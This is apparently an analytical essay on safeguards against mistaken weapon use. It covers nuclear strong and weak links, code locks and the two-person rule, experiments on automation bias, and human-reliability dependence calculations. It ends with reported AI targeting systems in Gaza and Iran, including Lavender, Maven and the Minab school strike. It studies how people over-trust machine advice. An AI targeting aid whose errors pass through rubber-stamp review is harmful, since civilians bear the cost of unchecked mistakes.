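Modern American weapons get this sign from a "unique signal", a long coded pattern of electrical pulses. Designers choose patterns that lightning, static electricity or a damaged cable is extremely unlikely to reproduce. The parts needed for a detonation sit behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. The only intended way through is a "strong link", a tough switch that lets energy through when it receives the right pattern and locks in the safe state if it receives any other.

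A weapon typically has two strong links with different patterns. The first responds to human intent, and a person has to supply its pattern because the weapon does not store it. The second responds to the weapon's flight, for example the acceleration of a launch. A bomb falling out of a broken aircraft might satisfy the second link, but no one would have supplied the intent pattern. If a crew member enters that pattern by mistake while the weapon is in storage, the second link is still not satisfied because the weapon has not flown.

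A "weak link" protects against accidents severe enough to destroy the barrier. The weapon cannot detonate without this part, and designers choose it to fail early. In a fire, the weak link fails while the strong links and the barrier are still intact, so the weapon no longer works by the time stray electricity could get through. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which must give way long before the steel around it melts. The weak link keeps the weapon safe by giving up the "always" half of the rule, which is reasonable when the weapon is already on fire.

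A strong link blocks a detonation until it receives proof of intent, so the weapon stays safe if no signal arrives. The friend-or-foe check on USS Gettysburg did not give an aircraft the same protection when no reply arrived. Nuclear designers can choose this default because the proof comes from their own side, whereas a friend-or-foe check depends on an aircraft that may be unable to answer.

### One in a billion and one in a million

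In a letter of 14 March 1968, Carl Walske, who chaired a committee that set requirements for nuclear weapons, gave numerical limits for their safety:

- In normal storage and operation, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident, such as a crash, fire or lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million for each weapon exposed.

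A "nuclear detonation" here means a nuclear energy release greater than that of four pounds of TNT. The limits cover only the period before the weapon receives the signal that begins arming it. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, keeps both figures.

The National Security Archive reports the standard differently, as an annual risk of no more than one in a million for an arsenal of at least 10,000 weapons. The versions roughly agree, because if each of 10,000 weapons has a one-in-a-billion chance over 30 years, the chance for the whole arsenal is about one in 3 million a year. The United States had 32 recorded nuclear weapon accidents, most of them between 1950 and 1968, or between one and two a year. At one in a million each, these would add between one and two chances in a million a year, or more if an accident involved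 several weapons. The annual risk therefore depends on how often accidents happen as well as how the weapons behave in them, so it mattered that the Air Force ended airborne alert in 1968.

Designers cannot confirm a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone. By the usual statistical rule, a part must pass about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000, and about 3 million to show that it fails less than once in a million. Wolfgang explains that designers instead put two systems in series, each of which may fail up to once in 1,000. The combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently. Donnell adds that tests could never cover every accident, so designers rely on physical properties such as melting points, which stay the same however the accident unfolds.

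The new designs reached the arsenal slowly. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, signed a letter arguing that the military should retire or modify seven types of air-delivered weapon. Sandia staff then showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which cites a history by the former Sandia official William Stevens, officials mostly responded with delay and, at one briefing, with fury. Some had reasoned that more studies and gradual improvements would be enough because no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. As late as 1990, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney banned one type of missile from alert bombers in peacetime because of doubts about its warhead.

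### Code locks and a second person

Engineers designed strong links and weak links mainly to guard against accidents. A person with access to a weapon and the means to arm it is a different problem, which grew as the United States stationed more weapons overseas. In October 1961, a Sandia report called for coded controls and a "two-man rule" under which nobody would have access to a weapon alone.

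A code lock, officially a "permissive action link", prevents a crew from arming or launching a weapon until someone enters the right code. Missile, submarine and bomber crews also need a code from outside, sent only after the President authorises an attack. A crew that wrongly concludes that war has begun therefore lacks a code it needs. The operator who fired at Flight 752 also needed permission, but the launcher could fire without it.

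The two-person rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. Wellerstein (2018) noted in *Two-man rule* that designers of the Titan II missile also set the two launch keys too far apart for one person to turn both at once. On bombers, experts thought the existing cockpit control made it "too easy to arm a bomb", so they added a second switch elsewhere that another crew member had to operate.

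The armed forces did not accept every such device. For its shipboard weapons, the Navy long insisted on a removable part that the local commander held until deciding to fire. But on submarine missiles the part would have delayed firing, a penalty Stevens called "intolerable". Pride could also be an obstacle. When Sandia staff called devices that sensed a weapon's flight "goofproofers", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

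### A correct signal for a wrong decision

These devices do not protect against a bad decision to use the weapon. The Department of Defense defines safety as preventing a nuclear detonation in all circumstances "except when directed by the President", who alone can authorise one. If a president believes a false warning of attack and sends a genuine order, the codes will be correct, both crew members will turn their keys, and the strong links will open. The numerical limits will not apply either, because they cover only the period before the weapon receives its signals.

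The crews' safeguards also make it harder for leaders to reconsider an order. They check that an order is authentic, but the two officers who confirm this learn nothing about the warning that led to it. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* discusses whether one person or a group should decide to use nuclear weapons, a question that had become prominent in the United States during Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Requiring a group decision would make a mistaken order less likely, but an enemy could hope to prevent retaliation by killing or isolating some of the group's members.

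An accident can still lead to a wrong decision. Carlson warned in 1959 that people might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of an unannounced nuclear war. By preventing the explosion, a strong link would also keep that false evidence of an attack from reaching a president, but it could not prevent false evidence from a faulty radar.

### Can extra safeguards reduce safety?

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that safeguards can create new dangers. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined the American nuclear arsenal and concluded that backup systems, discipline and learning from errors had not made it safe. After the September 11 attacks, he extended the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warning that posting more guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks they were meant to reduce.

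Sagan's argument is partly about common causes, single events that can defeat several safeguards at once. He devotes a chapter on redundancy to the B-52 that crashed near Thule air base in Greenland in January 1968 with four nuclear weapons aboard. The bomber was there as a backup for the base's missile-warning radar. If contact with the radar was lost, the bomber's crew could report whether the base was still there. But if the bomber's own weapons had caused a nuclear explosion at the base, contact with both the radar and the crew would have been lost, just as it might have been in a Soviet attack, so the safeguard against false alarms had created a new way for one to happen.

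Added safeguards also make a system more complicated, and Reason observes that elaborate layers of defence can make it opaque to the people who control it. In December 1964, technicians were checking the security electronics of a Minuteman missile in South Dakota when repeatedly removing and replacing a fuse set off a small rocket. The warhead fell about 75 feet to the bottom of the silo. In the 1980s, the Army's computerised launch exercises for the Pershing II missile stopped the countdown one second before takeoff. The Army intended them as protection against human error, but Stevens feared that they could lead to an uncontrolled launch, and an Army captain proposed a coded safety device on the missile's first stage to prevent one.

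People may also do less when they know others are also keeping watch. A guard may assume a colleague has checked the gate, and the second person in a two-person team may assume the first has read the instructions. Managers can also take greater risks because they feel protected. The assurances Eisenhower received may have had this effect, since they concerned plans to fly sealed weapons routinely. These flights exposed the weapons to far more crashes than storage would have.

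Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common causes. A simulation can show that such effects are possible under its assumptions, but not how large they are at a real base. The effects also differ between people and hardware. Adding a second strong link does not itself weaken the first, but it might make the engineer who tests them less careful.

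High-reliability theorists reply that some organisations do far better than this argument implies. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, studied air traffic control, flight operations on US Navy nuclear-powered carriers, and a Californian power grid, all of which ran hazardous, complex technology with very few failures. These theorists accept that people are not perfectly rational, but believe that well-designed organisations "can compensate for well-known human frailties", as Sagan fairly put it in a passage quoted by Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019).

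The reply is convincing for tasks that people do often and whose failures they can see. A carrier's crew lands aircraft day after day, and a bad landing is obvious at once. Nuclear crews never carry out the task they train for, so they get much less feedback. The lack of any accidental nuclear detonation is also weaker evidence than it looks. If each of the 32 American accidents had carried a 9 per cent chance of one, the chance of seeing none would still have been about one in twenty. Some of those weapons contained no fissile material, which weakens the evidence further. The accident record therefore cannot support the one-in-a-million claim, which has to rest on engineering.

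Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) think the two schools have talked past each other, partly because they failed to distinguish reliability from safety. At Goldsboro, for example, the first bomb's parachute, timer and batteries worked reliably, which is why it came so close to detonating. For a designer, the most useful part of Sagan's argument is therefore that the number of safeguards matters less than whether one event can defeat them all. Donnell's rules for Sandia reflect this by calling for several independent safety systems but as few safety-critical features as possible.

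Outsiders can rarely check whether a government follows such rules. The European Leadership Network's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025) urges nuclear-armed states to review their safeguards regularly and be more open about them. Governments would find it difficult to publish review results that revealed weaknesses, but an independent panel with access to secret data could at least report whether officials had acted on its last warnings.

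### What could carry over to weapons that fire in seconds

An air defence crew has far less time to act than the designers of a nuclear bomb could assume, and leaving its weapons on safe for too long can be fatal, as it was on USS Stark. The table sorts the nuclear safeguards by how much they would slow a shot. Its judgements about conventional weapons are inferred from how each safeguard works.

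| Safeguard | Delay when firing | Errors it could prevent | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal used only to show intent to fire | Very little | Firing by an order meant only to prepare | Firing at a misidentified target |
| Arming only after the weapon senses its own flight | None | An explosion in storage or on the launcher | Any error that leads to a real launch |
| A weak link | None | An explosion in a fire or crash | Any error by the crew |
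| A removable part held by a commander | Long, unless fitted beforehand | Launches in harbour or during drills | Errors after someone fits it |
| A code from headquarters for each shot | Often too long | Firing without permission | A mistake that headquarters shares |
| A second person for each shot | Some | A slip by one operator | A false belief that both hold |

The signal of intent is the most useful of these safeguards for a weapon like Patriot, where it would be a separate fire command. It would not need a long coded pattern, because the main danger is a misunderstood order rather than stray electricity. A single guarded control would be enough, and can take less than a second to operate.

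The Department of Energy's order of preference for controlling hazards would also suit conventional weapons. The Department tells managers to remove a hazard if they can, then to use engineered protection, preferably a kind that works without anyone acting, and to rely on procedures only where engineering cannot provide the protection. Taiwan's navy responded to its accidental launch with a new drill procedure, the least preferred option. Keeping live missiles off ships during inspections would have removed the hazard.

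Slower safeguards could still protect a fast weapon if crews completed them before a watch. When a threat becomes likely, two people could fit a removable part and enter a code from headquarters. One operator could then fire within seconds at any time in the next two hours. Headquarters would have no reason to send the code to a ship in harbour, so a crew practising at the console there could not launch anything. During the watch, these safeguards would not stop or slow an operator who fired at an airliner by mistake.

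## Experiments and error rates: how reliable a required human step is

A person who must approve every shot makes a weapon safer only if that person sometimes refuses a wrong one. Accident reports can't show how often this happens, because investigators study the cases in which somebody approved. Experimenters can measure it by deliberately giving people bad advice and counting how many take it. The results vary widely. Army cadets in one study gave in to wrong advice about one time in twelve, while inexperienced radiologists in another misread four in five mammograms when shown a wrong suggestion.

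### Students, online volunteers and a talking robot

Some of the earlier work on automation bias in weapons came from the design of a new Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that operators would be able to redirect in flight. The designers had to decide how much a computer should help an operator choose which missile to send to a new target. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, describes a test in which 64 engineering undergraduates chose a missile from a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student chose once with the computer's ranking of the candidates and once without it. Half also received intelligence that the computer had not considered, which made its top choice wrong.

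The students decided faster with the ranking but were not significantly more accurate. They made more errors when the ranking was wrong than when it was right, a difference that would arise by chance only about one time in 40 (p = 0.024). The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of information to take into account, which may explain part of that difference. Even so, the result led the designers to make their next prototype list every missile that could reach the target without recommending any.

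Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, and did this ten times. In most rounds, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and the participant could change their answer. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to beginners' overconfidence.

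Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily an error. It may even have been sensible, because participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing. The survey therefore shows who changes an answer on a machine's advice more clearly than it shows who relies on that advice too much.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a much stronger effect. They tested 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and 423 American adults online. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant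 then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's final answers were less accurate than chance, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. Participants were somewhat more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian" than the reverse, so the robot was less likely to persuade them to kill than to persuade them not to.

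None of the participants were soldiers, and the task resembled no real targeting procedure, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge. Once the marked pictures had gone, participants had nothing to check the robot against, and they never learned whether they had been right. The experiment is therefore a fair model of an operator whose only evidence is a vanished track and a computer's label, but not of one who can look again or call an air controller. Participants who thought the robot intelligent deferred to it more, but the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, and an equally confident stranger might have swayed them just as much.

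### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeated the aircraft test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

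Those percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right and nobody could be misled. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that the rates for trials with wrong advice were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The true rate for cadets could plausibly be from about 4 to 12 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but don't claim to have proved it. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct during practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, although the statistical model adjusts for this. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey, and none had yet served as an officer.

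Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, but the advice was randomly right or wrong whatever the description said. Kahn and colleagues take the difference as a sign of well-judged trust, though the cadets were trusting a description. Patriot crews in 2003 had also learned to trust their system, and it misidentified the Tornado.

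The same study probably greatly overstates how often people rejected correct advice. It reports that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of a machine's advice, far more common than automation bias. But the number of trials behind that figure matches all the easier trials with AI advice, so it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues also mistakenly cite the Vincennes as a case of aversion. They say Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner, but Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft, and the crew overlooked its data rather than rejecting an identification.

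Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of an AI system that recommends military targets on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the machine, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike if the information came from human intelligence officers rather than a machine, and giving them more detail removed the difference.

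This is a good reason to doubt that soldiers automatically defer to computers, but it does not show that they catch a computer's mistakes. Suppose officers approve 70 per cent of the strikes proposed by analysts and 60 per cent of those proposed by a machine (these figures are invented). They are averse to the machine, but if they approve its bad proposals as readily as its good ones, they still approve six in ten of the bad ones. An explanation that makes officers more willing to approve likewise helps only if it also makes the bad proposals look worse. The participants also knew they were in a study, and did not have to work at the pace of officers in Gaza, who reportedly approved some targets in as little as 20 seconds.

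Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, gave 62 US military cadets much longer to get to know their adviser, either a robot or a human, through three months of command exercises. The cadets then had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in a dilemma. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets (48 per cent) changed their choice, and the robot was as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

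The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors. Some cadets might have changed their minds only because they had to answer twice, and we can't tell how many because no comparison group reconsidered without advice. Still, an officer who reverses a decision about who should die, and reverses it again when the advice changes, provides little independent check on the adviser.

### When the machine is usually right

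*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who had skills and evidence that Holbrook's participants lacked. The radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

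When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that the least experienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. The drop was smaller among the most experienced, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Both groups could see the mammograms throughout, so access to the evidence was not enough to prevent these errors.

These figures come from a small simulation in another profession, and rating a mammogram involves more judgement than matching a wing shape to a guide. The experiment is relevant to weapons because it began with a run of correct suggestions. An operator whose computer has been right all week has reason to trust it, and that trust is dangerous when the computer is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

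When a computer becomes more accurate, its operator may catch a smaller share of its errors. In an invented example, a computer mislabels 10 per cent of aircraft and its operator misses 20 per cent of those errors, so 2 per cent of all aircraft keep a wrong label. An improved computer mislabels only 1 per cent, but the operator now trusts it and misses 60 per cent of its errors. The overall result is clearly better, since only 0.6 per cent of aircraft keep a wrong label, but the operator now catches 40 per cent of the computer's errors, down from 80 per cent. A commander who judges the operator by their performance with the old computer will overestimate the share of errors they catch with the new one.

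*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which automatic cues did not improve people's performance at the times of day when they were most alert. As people tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator who is asked "Are you sure?" may therefore confirm a worse answer with more confidence.

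### What a confirmation prompt adds

A confirmation prompt usually comes after the computer has done most of the work. Cummings and Guerlain warned that a human check is weak at that point. An operator who only confirms the computer's choice of missile hasn't compared the missiles personally, so they may not know which facts might rule one out and may accept the choice whether or not it is correct.

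Holbrook's experiment included something close to a confirmation step. After answering "enemy" or "civilian" for the second time, participants had to decide separately whether to fire, and an animation showed the site exploding if they did. Yet when the robot had disagreed with their first answer, their decision on whether to fire went against that answer 61.9 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 66.7 per cent online, about as often as they had reversed the identification itself. The robot had repeated its opinion just before they chose, so the extra step gave them no new reason to resist its advice.

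Those participants made only 12 firing decisions each. A crew may see the same prompt hundreds of times in drills, and none of these experiments measured how soon people stop reading it. If Norman is right about practised sequences, pressing "confirm" will eventually become just the last movement of firing. This probably takes fewer repetitions when the right answer is rarely "no", because a crew that has never seen the prompt stop a wrong shot learns that reading it is a waste of time.

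Designers have several ways to make a prompt harder to answer from habit:

- **Varied prompts.** Changing the wording or layout breaks up the practised movement, which should help against slips. It tells the operator nothing new about the target, and moving the buttons around can cause slips of its own.
- **Delays.** Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals.
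- **Forced entry.** The operator must type or select some fact about the target before the weapon will fire.
- **Warnings.** *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* of AI bias, according to a 2026 experiment of that name, in which people classified tissue samples. A general warning is not always enough, since Holbrook's robot gave one.

Forced entry looks the most promising for a firing control, but its value depends on where the operator finds the fact. An operator can copy a track number from the prompt into a box without checking anything about the aircraft. On the Vincennes, a useful version would have required someone to read the aircraft's altitude from the console twice, a few seconds apart, and enter both numbers. The second would have been higher than the first, contradicting the report that the aircraft was diving. The captain held fire for more than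 a minute, so he had time for this five-second step, but a crew with ten seconds before impact would not.

Another common proposal is to have people commit to an answer before they see the advice, but the experiments suggest that this isn't sufficient. Both the cadets and Holbrook's participants answered first. The cadets usually kept their answers when the AI was wrong, but Holbrook's participants usually gave theirs up. The studies differed in many ways, but one difference is that the cadets could check the aircraft against a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. A prompt is likely to work better if it shows the operator evidence than if it only asks for a second answer.

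A prompt cannot catch an error in which options the system left off the screen. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes a commander who sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the computer recommends from a commander whose system narrows the choices before they know there was a choice to make. In the second case, the operator may study every prompt carefully and still never see the alternative.

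### Two checkers and one display

How much a second person helps to catch errors depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones as the first, which engineers call dependence. Tetter, Gunter and Presley (2021), writing for the US nuclear regulator, define it as the effect of success or failure in one human action on the actions that follow.

The best-known way to calculate a second person's chance of error comes from the nuclear industry. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) is the draft of a guide to estimating human error that was completed in 1983. Its method starts with N, the chance that the second person errs when working alone, and raises it according to how closely that person's work depends on the first person's.

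Suppose a computer labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, and each of two operators, working alone, would miss the error one time in 100. The table gives the chance that both miss it.

| Dependence | Chance that the second misses what the first missed | With N = 0.01 | Chance that both miss it | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | – |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 | 6 times as high |
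| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 | 15 times as high |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50% | 1 in 200 | 50 times as high |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 | 100 times as high |

The low-dependence formula assumes that the second operator is certain to repeat the first one's failure in one case out of 20 and works independently in the other 19. The high-dependence formula splits the cases evenly. If each operator alone has a 0.01 probability of failing, the probability that both fail under high dependence is 0.01 × (1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.00505, or about one in 200.

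So at high dependence the second operator only halves the failures, whereas an independent one would cut them to a hundredth. Even if more training reduced the second operator's N from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the chance that both operators miss the error would still be about one in 200, because nearly all joint failures come from the half of cases in which the second operator simply follows the first. A navy would do better to spend its money on giving the second operator a different source of information.

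The cadets' results give a higher starting error rate than one in 100. If two officers each accept wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, both would accept it about once in 145 cases when they are independent, and once in 22 at high dependence.

A shared display makes two operators' errors dependent even if the operators never speak. Suppose a computer has labelled 1,000 friendly aircraft hostile. For nine, the screen shows nothing that could reveal the error, so anyone who relies on it will miss all nine. Each operator also overlooks one of the remaining 991 through inattention, and so misses ten in 1,000, or one in 100, as in the table. But the second operator misses at least nine of the ten that the first missed, or 90 per cent, which is well above the handbook's level for high dependence.

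Measuring each operator separately would not reveal this, because both would look 99 per cent reliable. A third operator at the same screen would miss the same nine aircraft. An air controller with another radar might also miss ten aircraft, but they would probably be different ones.

Talking adds to the problem, because if the first operator calls out "hostile", the second has to overcome a colleague's opinion as well as the computer's output. The second operator could instead record a judgement before hearing the first one's, which adds almost no time if they work in parallel. Another danger, which Sagan described, is that each person takes less care because somebody else is checking.

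### How far to trust the numbers

The handbook's fractions can mislead because they look precise, but analysts choose the level of dependence largely by judgement. In the example above, that choice changes the answer by a factor of up to 100. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether the dependence between the same two operators is low or high, and their estimates of how often both would fail would then differ more than eightfold. The method is more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how many aircraft a crew will shoot down.

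Leaving dependence out is worse, because it amounts to assuming the most favourable value. In a guide from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, analysts estimating the chance of human error rate the conditions that affect performance, then account for dependence as a separate step. Someone who claims that two approvals cut the chance of a mistaken shot to one in 10,000 has skipped that step.

The handbook's formulas also never give an error probability below N, because they allow only positive dependence, in which one error makes another more likely. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, point out that dependence can also be negative, so that an error is followed by a success. A second operator who knows that the first is tired or new may check more carefully than usual, and would then have an error probability below N.

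N varies with the setting, even for the same person. An operator may catch nearly every error from an unreliable computer on a quiet morning and miss most of those from a trusted one at the end of a night watch. A rate measured in one setting therefore can't simply be applied to another, and the handbook was written for power plants, where operators often have written procedures and more than a few seconds to act.

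If two operators must both approve a shot, either can block a justified one. Suppose each wrongly refuses to fire at 5 per cent of real attackers. The pair will let nearly 10 per cent through if their refusals are independent, but only 5 per cent if they always make the same refusals. Independence between operators therefore protects friendly aircraft but lets more real attackers through, and a ship in the open ocean might reasonably accept less independence than a battery underneath an air route.

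Armed forces could replace some of these guesses with measurements by inserting false labels into simulator sessions without warning, using the crew's real displays and normal watch lengths. They could then count how often the first operator misses the error, how often the second does, and how often both do. The last count would show directly how much the two operators' errors depend on each other. By the same statistical rule as for nuclear weapon parts, about 600 trials without a joint failure would show that the rate of such failures is below one in 200. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials, more than most forces could run, so that claim would have to rest on evidence that the two operators use separate information.

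## Target lists made by software and drones that choose targets: Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

In most of the automation bias experiments, each participant judged a few dozen targets at most. In Gaza and Iran, armies have reportedly used software that proposes thousands of targets for people to approve. In Ukraine, both sides are testing drones that pick their own target after launch. Nobody can call these drones back at that point, so protection depends on how much a person can decide before launch.

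### Lavender

The best-known claims about targeting software come from an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the Israeli army used an AI system of that name to mark Gazans as suspected members, including low-ranking ones, of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's sources said the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes. Officers could adopt its lists without thoroughly checking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source called the human staff a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, only to check that the target was a man.

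Nover gives the reported error rate as 10 per cent in *Israel's lethal AI*. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it. At 20 seconds each, five officers could check all 37,000 names in a working week of about 41 hours. But checking the target's sex catches an error only if the system has marked a woman. A man who shares a militant's name, or has a phone that once belonged to one, would pass, so the approval step added almost no information that could contradict the system's choice.

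These figures count people marked, not people killed, so we can't tell from them how many mistaken entries led to a strike. Other software may have increased the harm from each mistake. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, +972 also described a system called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when a marked person returned home, often to their family.

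The Israeli military denied the central claim. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and called Lavender "simply a database". In its full reply, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it added that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions.

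The denial and the investigation conflict less than they seem to, because the military described what its orders required and Abraham's sources described what they said they did. A database that combines intelligence about people can also produce a list of suspects, and officers can break a rule that requires an independent check. But the sources were anonymous, and the 20 seconds was one person's account of their own practice, so it should not be treated as an average for the whole army. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully judge the claims unless the military opened its systems to inspection. RUSI still thought the evidence pointed to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy.

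### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military has been much more open about using AI to find targets. Its main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Maven can rank targets by importance, name the unit best placed to strike each one and suggest a weapon. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. It used Anthropic's Claude model for part of this work until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over terms of use.

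Defense One (2026) describes the human work that targeting software speeds up. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units. Maven shortens at least some of these stages, though Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

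US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the campaign against Iran, according to a White House count cited by Klare. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in a video that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). In April he told a Pentagon briefing that "Humans are always in the loop" (New Kerala, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, 2026). A spokesman for the command, quoted by Jewish World Review, said that AI initially screened data so that analysts could concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. In these statements, officials did not say how long a person spent on each target or how many proposals people rejected.

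The pace of the strikes alone does not show how long staff spent reviewing each target. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, but planners could have spent months or years reviewing those targets beforehand. The pace in later weeks is better evidence, because staff were by then working partly from new lists. Over the 38 days, US forces hit an average of about 342 targets a day. A single team working around the clock would have had about four minutes for each target, while 20 teams would have had almost an hour and a half. Central Command has not published the number of teams.

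Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that in an earlier exercise, an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the larger staff had spent ten person-hours on each target (an invented figure), the smaller one could spend six person-minutes. Cutting the rest of that time is a pure gain if it was all spent copying data between systems, but a loss if some of it was spent noticing that the data were wrong.

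Press reports suggest that Maven played a very large role. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" could mean anything from proposing the target to displaying a map, so we can infer little from this figure about who or what chose the targets. Accuracy figures are scarce and old. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts. Those tests measured object recognition, such as telling a truck from a tree, in a version at least a year older than the one used in Iran.

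### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175, and at least 123 were children. The site had once been part of a military base.

Early reports played down the role of AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology. In May, Klare called AI's role unclear and reported that a preliminary Central Command assessment blamed old intelligence maps. In September, Bloomberg published a fuller account, citing officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises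 Bloomberg's account. Its headline overstates AI's role, because the investigators blamed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staffing cuts.

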